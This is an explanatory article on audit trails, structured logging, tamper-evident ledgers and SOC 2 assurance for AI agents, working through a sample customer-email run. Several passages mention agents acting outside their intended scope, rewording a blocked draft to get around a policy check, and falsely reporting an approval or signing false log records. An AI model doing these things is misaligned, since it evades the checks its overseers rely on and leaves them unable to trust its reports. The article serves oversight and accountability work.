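# Audit trails, structured logging and anomaly detection for AI agents, and what SOC 2 Type II assures

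## AI agents, their logs and who holds them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing tool calls to carry out a task. A tool call is the model's request for an action outside itself, such as querying a database or sending an email. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the call. A person reads a chatbot's text and decides what to do about it, but much of an agent's text goes straight to the harness, so a mistake can reach a customer before anyone at the company has read it.

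Companies that deploy agents need to know what the agents did and eventually to show it to someone else, so they keep logs, the records that software writes as it runs. They use other software to check the logs or live traffic for instructions that an outsider has planted in something the agent reads (prompt injection), or for behaviour that departs from the agent's normal pattern (anomaly detection). They also hire independent accountants to examine their controls, most often for a SOC 2 Type II report. Both the detection software and the accountants rely heavily on logs, so it matters whose machine wrote them.

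### How far deployment has gone

Estimates of how many companies run agents vary with the question. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June. At companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents in one or more functions, up from 27% a year earlier; at smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, asked 228 IT and security professionals a looser question in January 2026, and only 15% said their organisation had no agents in production, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*.

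Many of these agents can change things as well as read them. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the dominant open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. He separated tools that read or analyse from "action" tools, which alter something outside the agent, for example by sending email. Action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads and could not see whether anyone called a tool after downloading it. About 90% of the downloads were for software work, so the trend may not apply to agents in a sales office.

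For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which supplies the Claude models, drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public interface and had Claude classify them. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude tended to overestimate human involvement. About 0.8% of the actions, or 8,000 calls in the sample, looked irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer.

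Surveys by security companies suggest that AI agents have wide permissions, though these companies sell products meant to address the problem. 1Password, which sells software for managing credentials, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms, and 71% said their agents could reach sensitive information (Help Net Security, *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, 2026).

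### One email, step by step

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary case. A company's agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. Someone at the company must find out what happened, whether it broke a policy, and who or what was responsible.

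Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into the model, the harness, the tools and the environment, and treats each as a possible point of oversight. For records, it is more useful to divide the agent by owner. The provider supplies the model and usually runs it on its own servers. The deployer, the company that put the agent to use, runs the harness in the simplest arrangement. The tools also have owners, in this case whoever operates the customer database and whoever operates the mail service. Each of these parties could keep a record, but the records would cover different things.

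*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in enough detail to trace where the records could arise. An email agent built the same way would differ mainly in its tools.

Suppose the employee asks the agent to write to a customer about a late order. The harness, or the application around it, receives the request first and is the best place to record who asked, when and in what words. The provider receives the words a moment later, but it knows only what the harness passes on about the employee.

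The harness then assembles the context, which is everything the model will receive. In Codex this includes standing instructions, definitions of the tools the model may call, a note on permissions, a description of the local environment and finally the user's message. The harness sends these as a structured list, and the provider's server arranges them into the prompt and adds a system message. The deployer can therefore log exactly what it sent, but only the provider can log exactly what the model received. The two are close, but the difference might matter to an investigator checking whether the agent had an instruction to include account details.

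Next the provider's server runs the model, which outputs either a final message to the user or a tool call, in this case a query for the customer's record. The server could record all of this, including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. The deployer gets less than this; Codex, for example, receives a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted block that OpenAI's server can decrypt. The deployer can store the block but cannot read it to learn why the agent requested those fields.

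The harness now runs the query, and for the first time two parties hold evidence of the same event. The harness can log its request and the response. The database's owner can log the query, the credential that came with it and whatever the database did internally. The harness has little control over what happens inside the database. In Codex, for example, tools from outside MCP servers run outside the harness's sandbox and must enforce their own guardrails.

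The database returns the customer's record. The harness appends it to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the provider, because each new prompt in Codex begins with the full previous one. The customer's data has now passed through the provider's server, even if nobody thought of the provider as a holder of customer data. The latest prompt also contains the task's history until it grows too long, when Codex replaces the history with a shorter list that includes another encrypted item. A harness that saved only its current prompt would then lose the early steps. The provider may not have them either, since OpenAI offers a Zero Data Retention arrangement under which it keeps the customer's decryption key but not the data.

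With the record in its context, the model writes the email as part of a second tool call, to the mail service. The harness passes the call on, and the mail service delivers the email and can log the sender's account, the recipient's address and the time. The harness reports the result to the model, which writes a closing message to the employee, perhaps "I have emailed the customer", and the loop ends. The evidence that an email went out is in the records of the harness and the mail service, not in the closing message, which is model output like any other.

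Nian and colleagues extend the example to a case where the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent changed the text and tried again, and a human approved the second version. If the check runs in the harness, the blocked email never reaches the mail service, so the service logs only one ordinary message. Only the harness's log, or the provider's copy of the prompts, could show whether the agent corrected an honest mistake or got around a rule.

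The recipient has only the email. Companies rarely learn of a problem from someone outside. In a survey for Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), 65% of organisations said an agent had acted outside its intended scope. About 4% of the organisations surveyed first learned of trouble from a customer or an outside partner. Cequence sells protection for agents, and the survey could not count problems that no one noticed.

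### What each party is missing

A model provider may be unable to reconstruct what an agent did, even though every prompt passes through its servers. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's agent into one session, so its researchers had to study tool calls one at a time. It also can't tell whether an action really took place. An agent that orders a financial trade, for example, may be trading or may be running in a test. The exception is Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where the company can follow a session from start to finish because it also built the harness.

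A tool's owner, by contrast, knows that the action happened but often cannot tell that an agent took it. In the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey, 43% of organisations let agents act under a shared or generic service account, 31% let them act under a human user's identity, and 36% gave an agent its own identity. (Organisations could report more than one.) The survey's release, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), reports that 68% cannot clearly tell human from agent activity. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (2026) quotes Nudge Security, which tracks the AI tools in its customers' systems: "Your logs show the employee, not the agent". If the email agent used the employee's own mail account, an investigator with only the mail log would conclude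 that the employee wrote the email.

That leaves the deployer, which is in the best position if it runs the harness, but quite often it does not. Nudge Security found many agents that employees had built inside project trackers, customer databases and automation services. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and more than half had agents on two or more platforms. These agents run on the platform's machines, and their data often travels between cloud services without crossing the company's network. The platform's vendor operates the harness, so the deployer has only the records the vendor chooses to give it.

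So the evidence about one email may lie with several companies. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes the same problem at a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. Even if the bank were willing to pay for full logging, it would find the data spread across parties that do not share it. Responsibility, however, lies with the organisation that switched the agent on, according to Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio, whom Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) quotes as saying that the vendor is "never the answer". This is an executive's reading of regulators and courts, not a legal analysis, but a deployer would be unwise to assume that the vendor will be held responsible. The article also covers a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, in which 84% claimed visibility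 into how AI systems access their data, and 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

### Logging, monitoring, auditing and assurance

People use "logging" for several activities that serve different readers. The simplest is keeping a debugging log, which developers read to find out why the software failed. Because they are usually its only readers, they can change its format, record only a sample of events or delete it after a week. Developers would open this log if the email agent had crashed halfway through.

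Monitoring here means watching agents as they run, so that someone who can stop an agent learns of a problem while it is happening. The same information is much less useful the next morning. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. They separate the work into capturing what agents do, detecting failures in real time and having a person review what the detector flags. A company can do the first without either of the others. NIST, the US standards agency, uses "post-deployment monitoring" more broadly, for everything from tracking incidents to field studies.

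An audit trail is a record kept so that someone else can later establish what was done, by whom and with what authority. That person may be an internal investigator, a customer whose data went astray or a regulator. None of them was there, and some have reason to distrust the company that kept the record. For Nian and colleagues, the goal is accountability, which means an auditor can decide whether the agent complied and who was responsible. Accountability depends on auditability, which means the system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing is the work of reconstructing events from that evidence. By their account, a dashboard with every prompt and tool name may still be inadequate for an audit, for instance because nobody recorded the approvals or protected the entries from later changes. They think most deployed agent systems would fall short in some such way. Their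 measurements come from open-source projects, so extending this conclusion to commercial systems is a guess, though a reasonable one. A network administrator in the 1Password survey said a major outage took "forever" to trace because his company had almost no audit trails for non-human accounts.

Outside assurance deals more generally with whether a company runs its systems the way it claims to, typically for a buyer who has no access to the company's machines. A SOC 2 Type II report gives an independent accountant's opinion on whether a service company's controls were suitably designed and worked over a stated period. Because the report covers controls, it doesn't include records of individual emails.

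A buyer of an agent service therefore has reason to ask for both the logs and a SOC 2 report. With only the logs, the buyer has to trust that the vendor's staff recorded everything and altered nothing. A SOC 2 report may offer some independent evidence on how the vendor controls access and changes to its systems, but it doesn't show what the agent told the customer. Many deployers expect to struggle when asked for evidence about their agents. In a survey that the identity company Strata commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 84% of respondents doubted they could pass a compliance audit focused on agent behaviour or access controls.

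## What a structured record of an agent run must contain

A structured log has entries with named, typed fields that a program can query. If each entry has separate fields for the tool, the recipient and the time, a program can list every email sent to one address last month. Developers choose the set of fields, called the schema, before the agent runs, and their choice limits what an investigator can find out afterwards.

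### The email as five log entries

Suppose the harness in the email example kept the log below (the details are invented), with the full text of each draft stored elsewhere.

| Time | Event | Details | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Request | Employee E-17 asks for an email to customer C-44 about a late order | – |
| 10:02:14 | Read | Customer database, query for C-44; result: name, email address, order status, account number | – |
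| 10:02:31 | Block | Draft A to C-44; rule against account numbers in emails | – |
| 10:05:20 | Review | Harness shows draft B to a reviewer | Granted by E-09 |
| 10:05:21 | Send | Draft B to C-44; mail service accepts it | – |

Suppose also that the company has three rules. The agent may read only the record of the customer in the request. A draft blocked by the policy check may not go out unchanged. Someone other than the requester must approve every email to a customer. A program can check all three from these entries. The customer number is the same in the request and the query, draft B differs from draft A, and E-09 and E-17 are different people.

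Without the approval field, the log would still show that the harness showed draft B to a reviewer and sent it a second later. An investigator would probably guess that the reviewer approved it. But the entries would look the same if the reviewer had refused and a faulty harness had sent the email anyway, or if E-17 had reviewed their own request. Nobody could use this log to check the third rule for any email, though the first two would be as easy to check as before.

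### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues base their framework on what an auditor should be able to report: an action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and what protects the evidence from alteration. Each part depends on a different property of the record, so the framework has five conditions.

The first is action recoverability. The record must cover every action that matters to a policy, such as a tool call, a file operation, an approval or a handoff to another agent, in enough detail to reconstruct it. The action coverage rate is the number of relevant actions with at least one entry, divided by the number that took place. An entry can still lack details an investigator needs, so record fidelity measures the average share of necessary fields present for the actions with an entry. If the second entry above read only "customer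 database, 10:02:14", coverage would still be 100%, but fidelity for that action would be 50% if an investigator needed the tool, the time, the query and the result.

Lifecycle coverage is about whether the record shows the phases of a run, including retries, fallbacks and approvals. Without the "Block" entry, the log would show only the approved email, not the agent's first attempt. To measure this, Nian and colleagues divide a run into stretches of consecutive steps in the same phase. Lifecycle phase coverage is the share of stretches that an auditor can identify from the record. Gap burden is the total length of the remaining stretches, in steps or in time. Both measures are needed because a run with one of its ten stretches missing from the record has 90% coverage whether that stretch lasted one step or a thousand.

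These measures are hard to apply outside tests because they compare the record with what really happened. In a disputed run, a log without a "Block" entry looks the same whether the check blocked nothing or the harness failed to record a block. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may help, but they leave the problem open.

Policy checkability means that a program can decide from the record whether the agent complied with a policy. A check can return "comply", "violate" or "undecidable". The structural policy decidability rate is the share of policies for which the check returns "comply" or "violate". In the example, removing the approval field lowers this rate from three out of three to two out of three. Audit detection latency is the time between a violation and when the record is sufficient to establish it.

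To attribute responsibility for an action, an auditor needs a chain from whatever carried it out back to the person who started it. For the email, the chain might run from the mail tool to the agent, then to E-09, who approved the draft, and then to E-17. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain. Attribution chain depth is the average length recovered, counting back from the tool and stopping at the first gap. Without the approval field, the depth for this email drops from four to two, even though E-17's name is still in the first entry. Attribution is harder when several agents work together, because the log may record which agent called a tool but not which agent delegated the task.

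The last condition is evidence integrity, or protection of the record against unnoticed changes. The framework's strongest level of protection is a signed chain of entries.

A run counts as auditable if its measurements meet thresholds that the deployer sets. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set them and have not carried out a complete audit of a deployed system. For now, the framework is more useful as a list of questions to ask about a log than as a pass-fail test. Their argument that five conditions are enough is also informal. For example, they treat privacy as a constraint on how a company collects evidence rather than as a sixth condition.

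### When a missing field makes a policy undecidable

The deleted approval field is an example of a general proposition in *Auditable Agents*. Deciding a structural policy, meaning a rule that a program can check, requires certain fields. If one of those fields is missing from the record of every step in the run that could bear on the policy, the policy is undecidable from that record.

The proof follows from the definition. A policy is decidable only if the recorded fields, pooled across the relevant steps, include everything on the list. One field is missing from the pool, so the policy is not decidable from that record. Nian and colleagues call this "not a deep result", but it matters in practice because recording more entries with the same fields does not help. A company that sends a million emails without recording approvals cannot show that any of them were approved. If it adds the field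 tomorrow, it can check only the emails sent from then on.

The definition is a little too strict for rules with several parts. Suppose a company requires that a second person approve each email and that the recipient already be a customer. An email to a non-customer breaks this rule whether or not anyone approved it, so an investigator can prove the violation from a log with no approval field. The definition would still count the policy as undecidable. Without a field that such a rule depends on, an investigator can sometimes prove a violation, but the company can never prove that it complied, which is what a deployer usually needs the record to show.

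A larger limitation is that the proposition covers only structural policies. The recipient in the original example complained that the email disclosed information it should not have. A program cannot yet determine from a set of fields whether a disclosure was improper, because that depends on the meaning of the text and the circumstances. With a complete log, an investigator could establish that E-09 approved draft B before it went out, but someone would still have to read the draft to decide whether E-09 should have approved it.

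An investigator might find the missing information outside the log, such as a request for approval in E-09's mailbox. Nian and colleagues also tested a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent generates, so that an auditor with the right key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed about 82% to 87% of tokens (the word fragments that models work with) to the correct agent. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, attribution at the level of whole agents was 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for the other methods they tested. The method might help an auditor assign responsibility between agents, but it cannot show that a person clicked "approve", and the researchers do not claim that it supports policy checking.

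### Two formats for the same run

A deployer doesn't have to invent its own schema. The main candidate for a shared one comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does. It records each run as a trace, which is a set of linked spans that each describe one timed step, such as a call to a model.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to the fields of a span. When a program invokes an agent, it must always record the type of operation and the provider. It must also record the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation and the model, where these are available. Token counts and settings such as temperature are recommended. The system instructions and message history are "opt-in", so the record omits the text of a run unless someone turns on those fields. OpenObserve,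 which sells software for storing such records, explains that this is because prompts and responses routinely contain personal information.

These conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, followed them up to version 1.41 in May and found no public timetable for a stable release. The project moved them to a separate repository in June. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reported that, as of 21 August, the repository still marked them as "Development" and had no official release. Existing logging tools are also supposed to keep using their older version of the conventions by default. A deployer that collects spans from several agent frameworks may therefore receive different fields for the same kind of event, and a query written for one framework could miss events from the others.

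The Agent Audit Trail was designed for auditors from the start. Sharif (2026) proposes it in *Agent Audit Trail*, an internet-draft. Internet-drafts are working documents for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit one, and this is an individual submission, not an adopted standard. Version 01 appeared in August 2026 and expires in February 2027.

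Every entry in Sharif's format has twelve mandatory fields, including the time, the agent and its version, the session, the type of action, the outcome and a link to the previous entry. The seven action types include tool calls, decisions, escalations to a person and errors. Version 01 added a field that shows whether the recorder, such as the harness, wrote the entry before, during or after the action. Under the earlier version, a company could log an action as "denied" after the event and still follow the format, without evidence that a check had stopped the action in time. When the agent's decision process denies an action, the format now requires an entry written before execution.

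To protect privacy, the format forbids raw inputs and outputs in the trail and replaces them with hashes, short fingerprints computed from the text. An investigator who already has a copy of an email can confirm that it matches the hash, but cannot recover the email's text from the hash. A company that wants to keep the text has to store it in a separate system and link it to the trail. If that system is gone, the trail shows that the agent queried a customer database but not which details it received.

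Applied to the five entries above, the two formats leave different gaps:

| Entry | OpenTelemetry | Sharif |
|---|---|---|
| Request by E-17 | Conversation identifier; no field for the requester | Session identifier; no field for the requester |
| Read | Tool span; message text only if someone turns it on | Tool name and hashes of the query and response |
| Block | No dedicated field for a policy decision | Outcome "denied", recorded beforehand; reasons optional |
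| Approval by E-09 | No dedicated field | Recipient of the escalation; human intervention in an optional field |
| Send | Tool span with its timing | Tool name, outcome and hash of the parameters |

Sharif's worked example shows why the missing requester matters. A payment agent transfers £500 and leaves six entries. The first gives the trigger as an "api_request" and names no one. The agent approves the payment itself, recording a confidence of 0.97, a reference to the payment policy and a hash of the reasoning. An auditor could establish that the agent checked a sanctions list and authorised the payment before making it, but not who wanted the money moved or whether that person was entitled to ask.

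Deployers can close these gaps by adding their own fields, and Sharif says software that processes the entries should preserve details it doesn't recognize. That may be enough for a company that investigates only its own agents. But an outside auditor or a customer with several vendors would have to learn what each company called its approval field and what it meant by "approved", which is the problem a shared format is supposed to solve.

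### What agents record in practice

Direct evidence about the logs of deployed agents is scarce. *Auditable Agents* relies mainly on a scan of six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, for its evidence on current practice. The scanner checked their code for insecure patterns without running it and produced 617 findings. It rated 269 (44%) as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% of all findings concerned tools that accept input from the model without validating it.

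These are security findings, and none measures whether a project records approvals or failed attempts. Nian and colleagues use them only as indirect evidence, reasoning that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce records an auditor can trust. That is plausible, but the connection is loose, since a project could have a dangerous tool and an excellent log of everything the tool did.

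The count of 617 findings across the six projects also needs caution, because some may not be real flaws. The researchers built the scanner themselves, and when they ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automated triage discarded 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. Most of the discarded findings concerned privileges that OpenClaw deliberately gives to extensions. The false-positive rate for the six projects may be quite different.

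The same researchers checked eleven earlier works on agent safety, monitoring and accountability against their five conditions. None covered all five, and lifecycle coverage and evidence integrity were the most neglected. The comparison covers what the works specify, so a company's private system could be better.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study by Kekatos and colleagues that replayed existing agent runs through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps. Using general rules, the program caught most of the attack sequences, but it also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs because it could not distinguish authorised actions from unauthorised ones. Without recorded approvals, a reviewer would have to examine nearly a third of the harmless runs. The runs came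 from research benchmarks, whose designers had little reason to record approvals, so companies may record them more often.

### What happens between the steps

Even a log with every tool call and approval can miss the cause of a failure. Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, argue that many failures happen while the harness moves an agent's information between four stores: the context the model currently sees, the session history, a memory that lasts between sessions, and the outside environment. The harness does this when it reads a web page, for example, or saves a note to memory. They distinguish eight such transfers and propose that the harness write a record at each one.

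One of the eight is compaction, in which the harness replaces a long history with a summary. Suppose E-17 says at the start of a long session that no email may mention a customer's debts. If the summary omits this, the agent may later write an email about debts without any sign of disobedience. An ordinary trace could accurately record the model calls before and after the summary, but it would have no entry showing that the instruction was lost. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which compaction methods kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints. They propose that the harness list the constraints before compaction and record which ones the summary kept.

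A similar loss can happen when the harness merges notes in long-term memory. A note that a customer claims to be owed a refund might become a statement that the company owes one. In another cited study, merging removed the limits on how an agent could use a piece of information in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored note with the authority of its source eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. The label has to stay with the information through every later transfer, or an investigator who finds the note won't know that it came from the customer.

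Undoing a step can also cause errors. A harness may restore an agent's files and conversation to an earlier point while the model server keeps its cache, the intermediate results it stores to avoid processing the same text twice. In tests with open-weight models, leftover cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. A log of prompts could not have revealed the cause, because the discarded text was no longer in the request. Shah and Kathrotia propose recording which cache belonged to which restored state. They expect the problem mainly where a server keeps a session's cache after an aborted step.

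The worked example records an approval in a single field. The proposed record adds an identifier for the approval and a count of how often the harness has used it, because the harness may act on one approval several times when an agent retries a task or resumes after a crash. E-09's approval of draft B could then cover two emails, and both would appear authorised in the log.

All eight transfers would use the same kind of record. It contains:

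- the time, step, session and type of transfer
- who or what acted, for whom, and under which approval
- identifiers, hashes and trust labels for the information that went in
- the same details for the information that came out
- the checks that ran, their results and the constraints still in force
- for actions and undone steps, the saved states and the server cache they belong to

According to Shah and Kathrotia, OpenTelemetry's spans cover only part of the first two items, such as times, component roles and tool call identifiers. The spans omit details such as trust labels, constraints that a summary dropped, the origin of merged memories and the number of times an approval was used.

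They tested the design on 240 runs, half of them harmless and half with a deliberate fault, such as a repeated approval or a lost constraint:

| Record | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

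The OpenTelemetry version flagged so many harmless runs because, as in the replay study, it had no lasting record of approvals. The fixed checks missed only constraints that a summary had lost through paraphrase. A program cannot find these by matching identifiers, so catching them takes an additional model call. When the researchers removed the fields that trace where information came from, the share of faulty steps they could identify fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. Removing the approval and cache fields instead reduced it to 65.0%.

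The comparison favours the new design because Shah and Kathrotia chose faults that occur at the transfers they record. A format without fields for those transfers was almost certain to miss the faults. The test shows that the extra fields are enough to find such faults, but not how often the faults happen in a company's agents. Shah and Kathrotia have not yet tested the system on live workloads.

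The records appear to take little time or storage. The fixed checks and logging took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the eight transfers and 81.6 microseconds for the eighth, compaction. The extra model calls would take far longer. The average record was 524 bytes, or about half a megabyte for a thousand transfers, although the full text and any screenshots need much more space.

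Adding the records requires changing the harness but not the model, so a deployer that runs its own harness can start without the provider's help. A commercial provider may, however, hide the state of its cache. Shah and Kathrotia recommend starting with actions and authorisation. They suggest logging each tool call with its arguments, time and approval, and keeping the approvals outside the prompt.

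## Tamper-evident logs and what they prove

An investigator who reads "Granted by E-09" in the approval field still has to decide whether to believe it. Calling the log "immutable" doesn't settle the matter, because the word runs together four properties that a record can have or lack separately:

- unchanged: nobody has altered an entry since the software wrote it
- complete: no entry is missing, whether because someone deleted it or because nothing recorded the event
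- true: the entry was correct when the software wrote it
- independent: the agent could not influence whatever wrote the entry

Suppose the harness wrote "Granted" because the agent reported an approval, but E-09 never saw the draft. The entry would be false even if nobody edited it afterwards. If the harness had failed to record the blocked draft, the log would be incomplete even if the other four entries were all true and unchanged.

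### A chain of five entries

The usual way to reveal later changes is a hash chain. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the fingerprint is 32 bytes long however long the text is, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. The logging software computes each entry's hash from the entry's contents together with the previous hash:

hash of entry *n* = SHA-256(hash of entry *n* − 1, contents of entry *n*)

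Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe an open-source ledger that works this way. The first entry has no predecessor, so the ledger uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead. Applied to the email log, the chain might look like this, with invented four-character hashes in place of real ones:

| Entry | Previous hash | Hash as first written | Hash if someone alters entry 3 and rebuilds |
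|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Request | GENESIS | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 Read | 7c1e | b204 | b204 |
| 3 Block | b204 | 59af | e6d3 |
| 4 Review | 59af | 13c8 | a07b |
| 5 Send | 13c8 | f492 | 2d5e |

Someone at the company changes the reason for the block in entry 3 to a spelling mistake, to hide that the agent tried to send an account number. A program that checks the chain recomputes the entry's hash, gets e6d3, finds 59af in the log and reports a mismatch. If the forger replaces 59af with e6d3, the mismatch moves to entry 4, which still has 59af as its previous hash. Correcting that changes the hash of entry 4, which then no longer matches the previous hash in entry 5.

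But the forger can keep recomputing hashes to the end of the log. Three new hashes make the whole log consistent again, and computing them requires no secret and almost no time. Anyone who can rewrite the entire log can therefore rebuild the chain, and a checker who has only the log won't detect the change.

The forgery fails if someone outside the forger's control has a copy of an earlier hash. Suppose the company had sent f492 to its customer's accountant at 10:06. The rebuilt log ends in 2d5e, and the forger cannot find a different set of five entries that ends in f492. The accountant needs only the hash, so the company doesn't have to disclose the entries in advance. Entries made after 10:06 are not protected in this way until the company sends another hash.

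A lodged hash also reveals missing entries at the end of the log, which a chain alone does not. If someone deletes entries 4 and 5 from a five-entry log, the first three still match each other. The ledger's checking program reports how many entries it examined, but the auditor would have to know from another source that there should have been five. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor who replays the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, which is too strong a claim for an unsigned chain.

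The March version of Sharif's format has a related weakness. Each record holds the previous record's hash but not its own, so in an unsigned chain someone could edit the latest record without causing a hash mismatch.

### Signatures and deleted keys

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the logging software signs the final hash, an intruder without the private key can still rebuild the chain but cannot sign its new final hash.

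How much a signature proves depends on where the key is kept. Software that signs entries as it writes them needs access to the key, so an intruder who takes over the machine may be able to use the key too. In Sharif's March version, the optional signature is made with the agent's own private key. It shows that someone with that key signed the record, but an agent that can use the key freely can sign a false record as easily as a true one. A dishonest company can also sign a second version of its own log. An outsider could prove this only by producing an earlier signed hash that conflicts with the second version.

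Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, found a way to protect old entries even when an intruder gets the current key. The logging machine and a trusted machine start with the same secret key. For each entry, the logging machine:

1. adds the entry to a hash chain
2. computes a code from the newest hash and the current key, which nobody can compute without that key
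3. hashes the key to get the next key, and permanently deletes the old one

An intruder who arrives after entry 5 finds only the sixth key. Hashing works in one direction, so the intruder cannot recover the third key to compute a valid code for an altered entry 3. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can derive all the others and check every code. The two machines also exchange messages when the log starts, and the logging machine writes a special last entry when it closes the log. An intruder who arrives later therefore cannot pretend the log never existed, or cut a closed log short and close it again at an earlier point.

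Schneier and Kelsey point out that once intruders control the machine, they can make it write whatever they want, so no method of this kind protects later entries. Cryptography can help someone notice that a log has been deleted, but preventing deletion takes something like a write-once disk or a paper printout. They add that the scheme is unnecessary where a fast, reliable connection to the trusted machine is always available, because the logging machine can send each entry there immediately. Most business agents are online whenever they work, so deployers can usually use this simpler method.

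The trusted machine can derive every key, so whoever runs it could forge the entire log. If the deployer runs both machines, the scheme protects the deployer against tampering by an intruder, and perhaps by its own agent, but it does not protect customers or other outsiders against forgery by the deployer.

### Proving one entry out of a million

Hash chains are awkward for a customer who wants to check a single email. To connect that email's entry to the final hash, the company has to supply data for every later entry, and most of those entries concern other people.

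A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. The software hashes each entry, then hashes each pair of hashes together, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. This hash, called the root, depends on every entry in the log.

If the customer has entry 3 of an eight-entry log and a trustworthy copy of the root, the company can prove that the entry is in the log with three hashes, because 8 = 2³. The company first supplies the hash of entry 4, which the customer combines with the hash of entry 3. It then supplies the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, which lets the customer compute a hash for the first four entries. With the combined hash of entries 5 to 8, the customer can compute the root and compare it with the copy.

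Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof that an entry is in it. A full tree of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. With a hash chain, the proof for a randomly chosen entry in the same log would take about half a million hashes on average, or nearly 17 megabytes.

Crosby and Wallach built a log of this kind and tested it on 80 million events (*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, 2009). A proof for a random event took about 3,100 bytes, whereas a proof in a hash chain would need an average of 40 million hashes. Their proofs can contain up to two hashes per level of the tree because they also trace the path to the log's latest entry. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when another machine did the signing, so such a log should rarely be too slow for a company's agents.

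Crosby and Wallach assume that the company keeping the log may be completely dishonest. The company signs a new root after each entry, and it must be able to prove on request that a given entry is in the log, as above, and that today's log extends yesterday's. For the second proof, it supplies a small set of hashes from which an auditor can compute both the old root and the new one. A company that has rewritten an old entry cannot supply these hashes.

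Their design can also prove that a search result is complete. If the software marks every blocked draft when it enters the log, and carries the marks up the tree, an auditor can ask for all the blocked drafts and check that the company has left none out. The proof covers only drafts that the software marked correctly. A client that submits false entries will get valid proofs that those entries are in the log.

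Crosby and Wallach write that "if the log is never examined, then tampering cannot be detected". A company that knows nobody will ever check a particular root can rewrite the entries under it. It could also show different histories to different customers, and each would find their own version consistent. The clients that submit entries therefore have to pass the signed roots to auditors immediately, the auditors have to compare what they receive, and at least one auditor has to be honest. Crosby and Wallach suggest that independent accounting firms could run such checks on their clients' log servers.

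### Four integrity levels and one ledger

Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection on a scale from 0 to 3. The scale describes the mechanism, so it is worth asking at each level what a person with full control of the system could still do:

| Level | Protection | What a person in full control could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Change anything unnoticed |
| 1 | Append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes link them | Get around the storage rules and edit entries |
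| 2 | Hash-chained | Rebuild the chain |
| 3 | Digitally signed, so a third party can check without relying on the original system | Rebuild and sign again, if they have the key |

A higher level therefore does not always provide better evidence. An append-only store run by an outside company may resist tampering by a dishonest deployer better than a signed log whose key the deployer holds.

Tamper-evident protection is less useful when added later. If a company signs last year's log today, the signature can reveal changes made from today onwards, but not any edits made before then. Only two of the eleven earlier works that Nian and colleagues compared had any tamper-evident protection.

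Added delay does not explain this. Aegis, the researchers' own tool, intercepts each tool call, checks it against the deployer's policies and writes a signed, hash-chained record, which puts it at level 3. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call across 1,000 calls, while the model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

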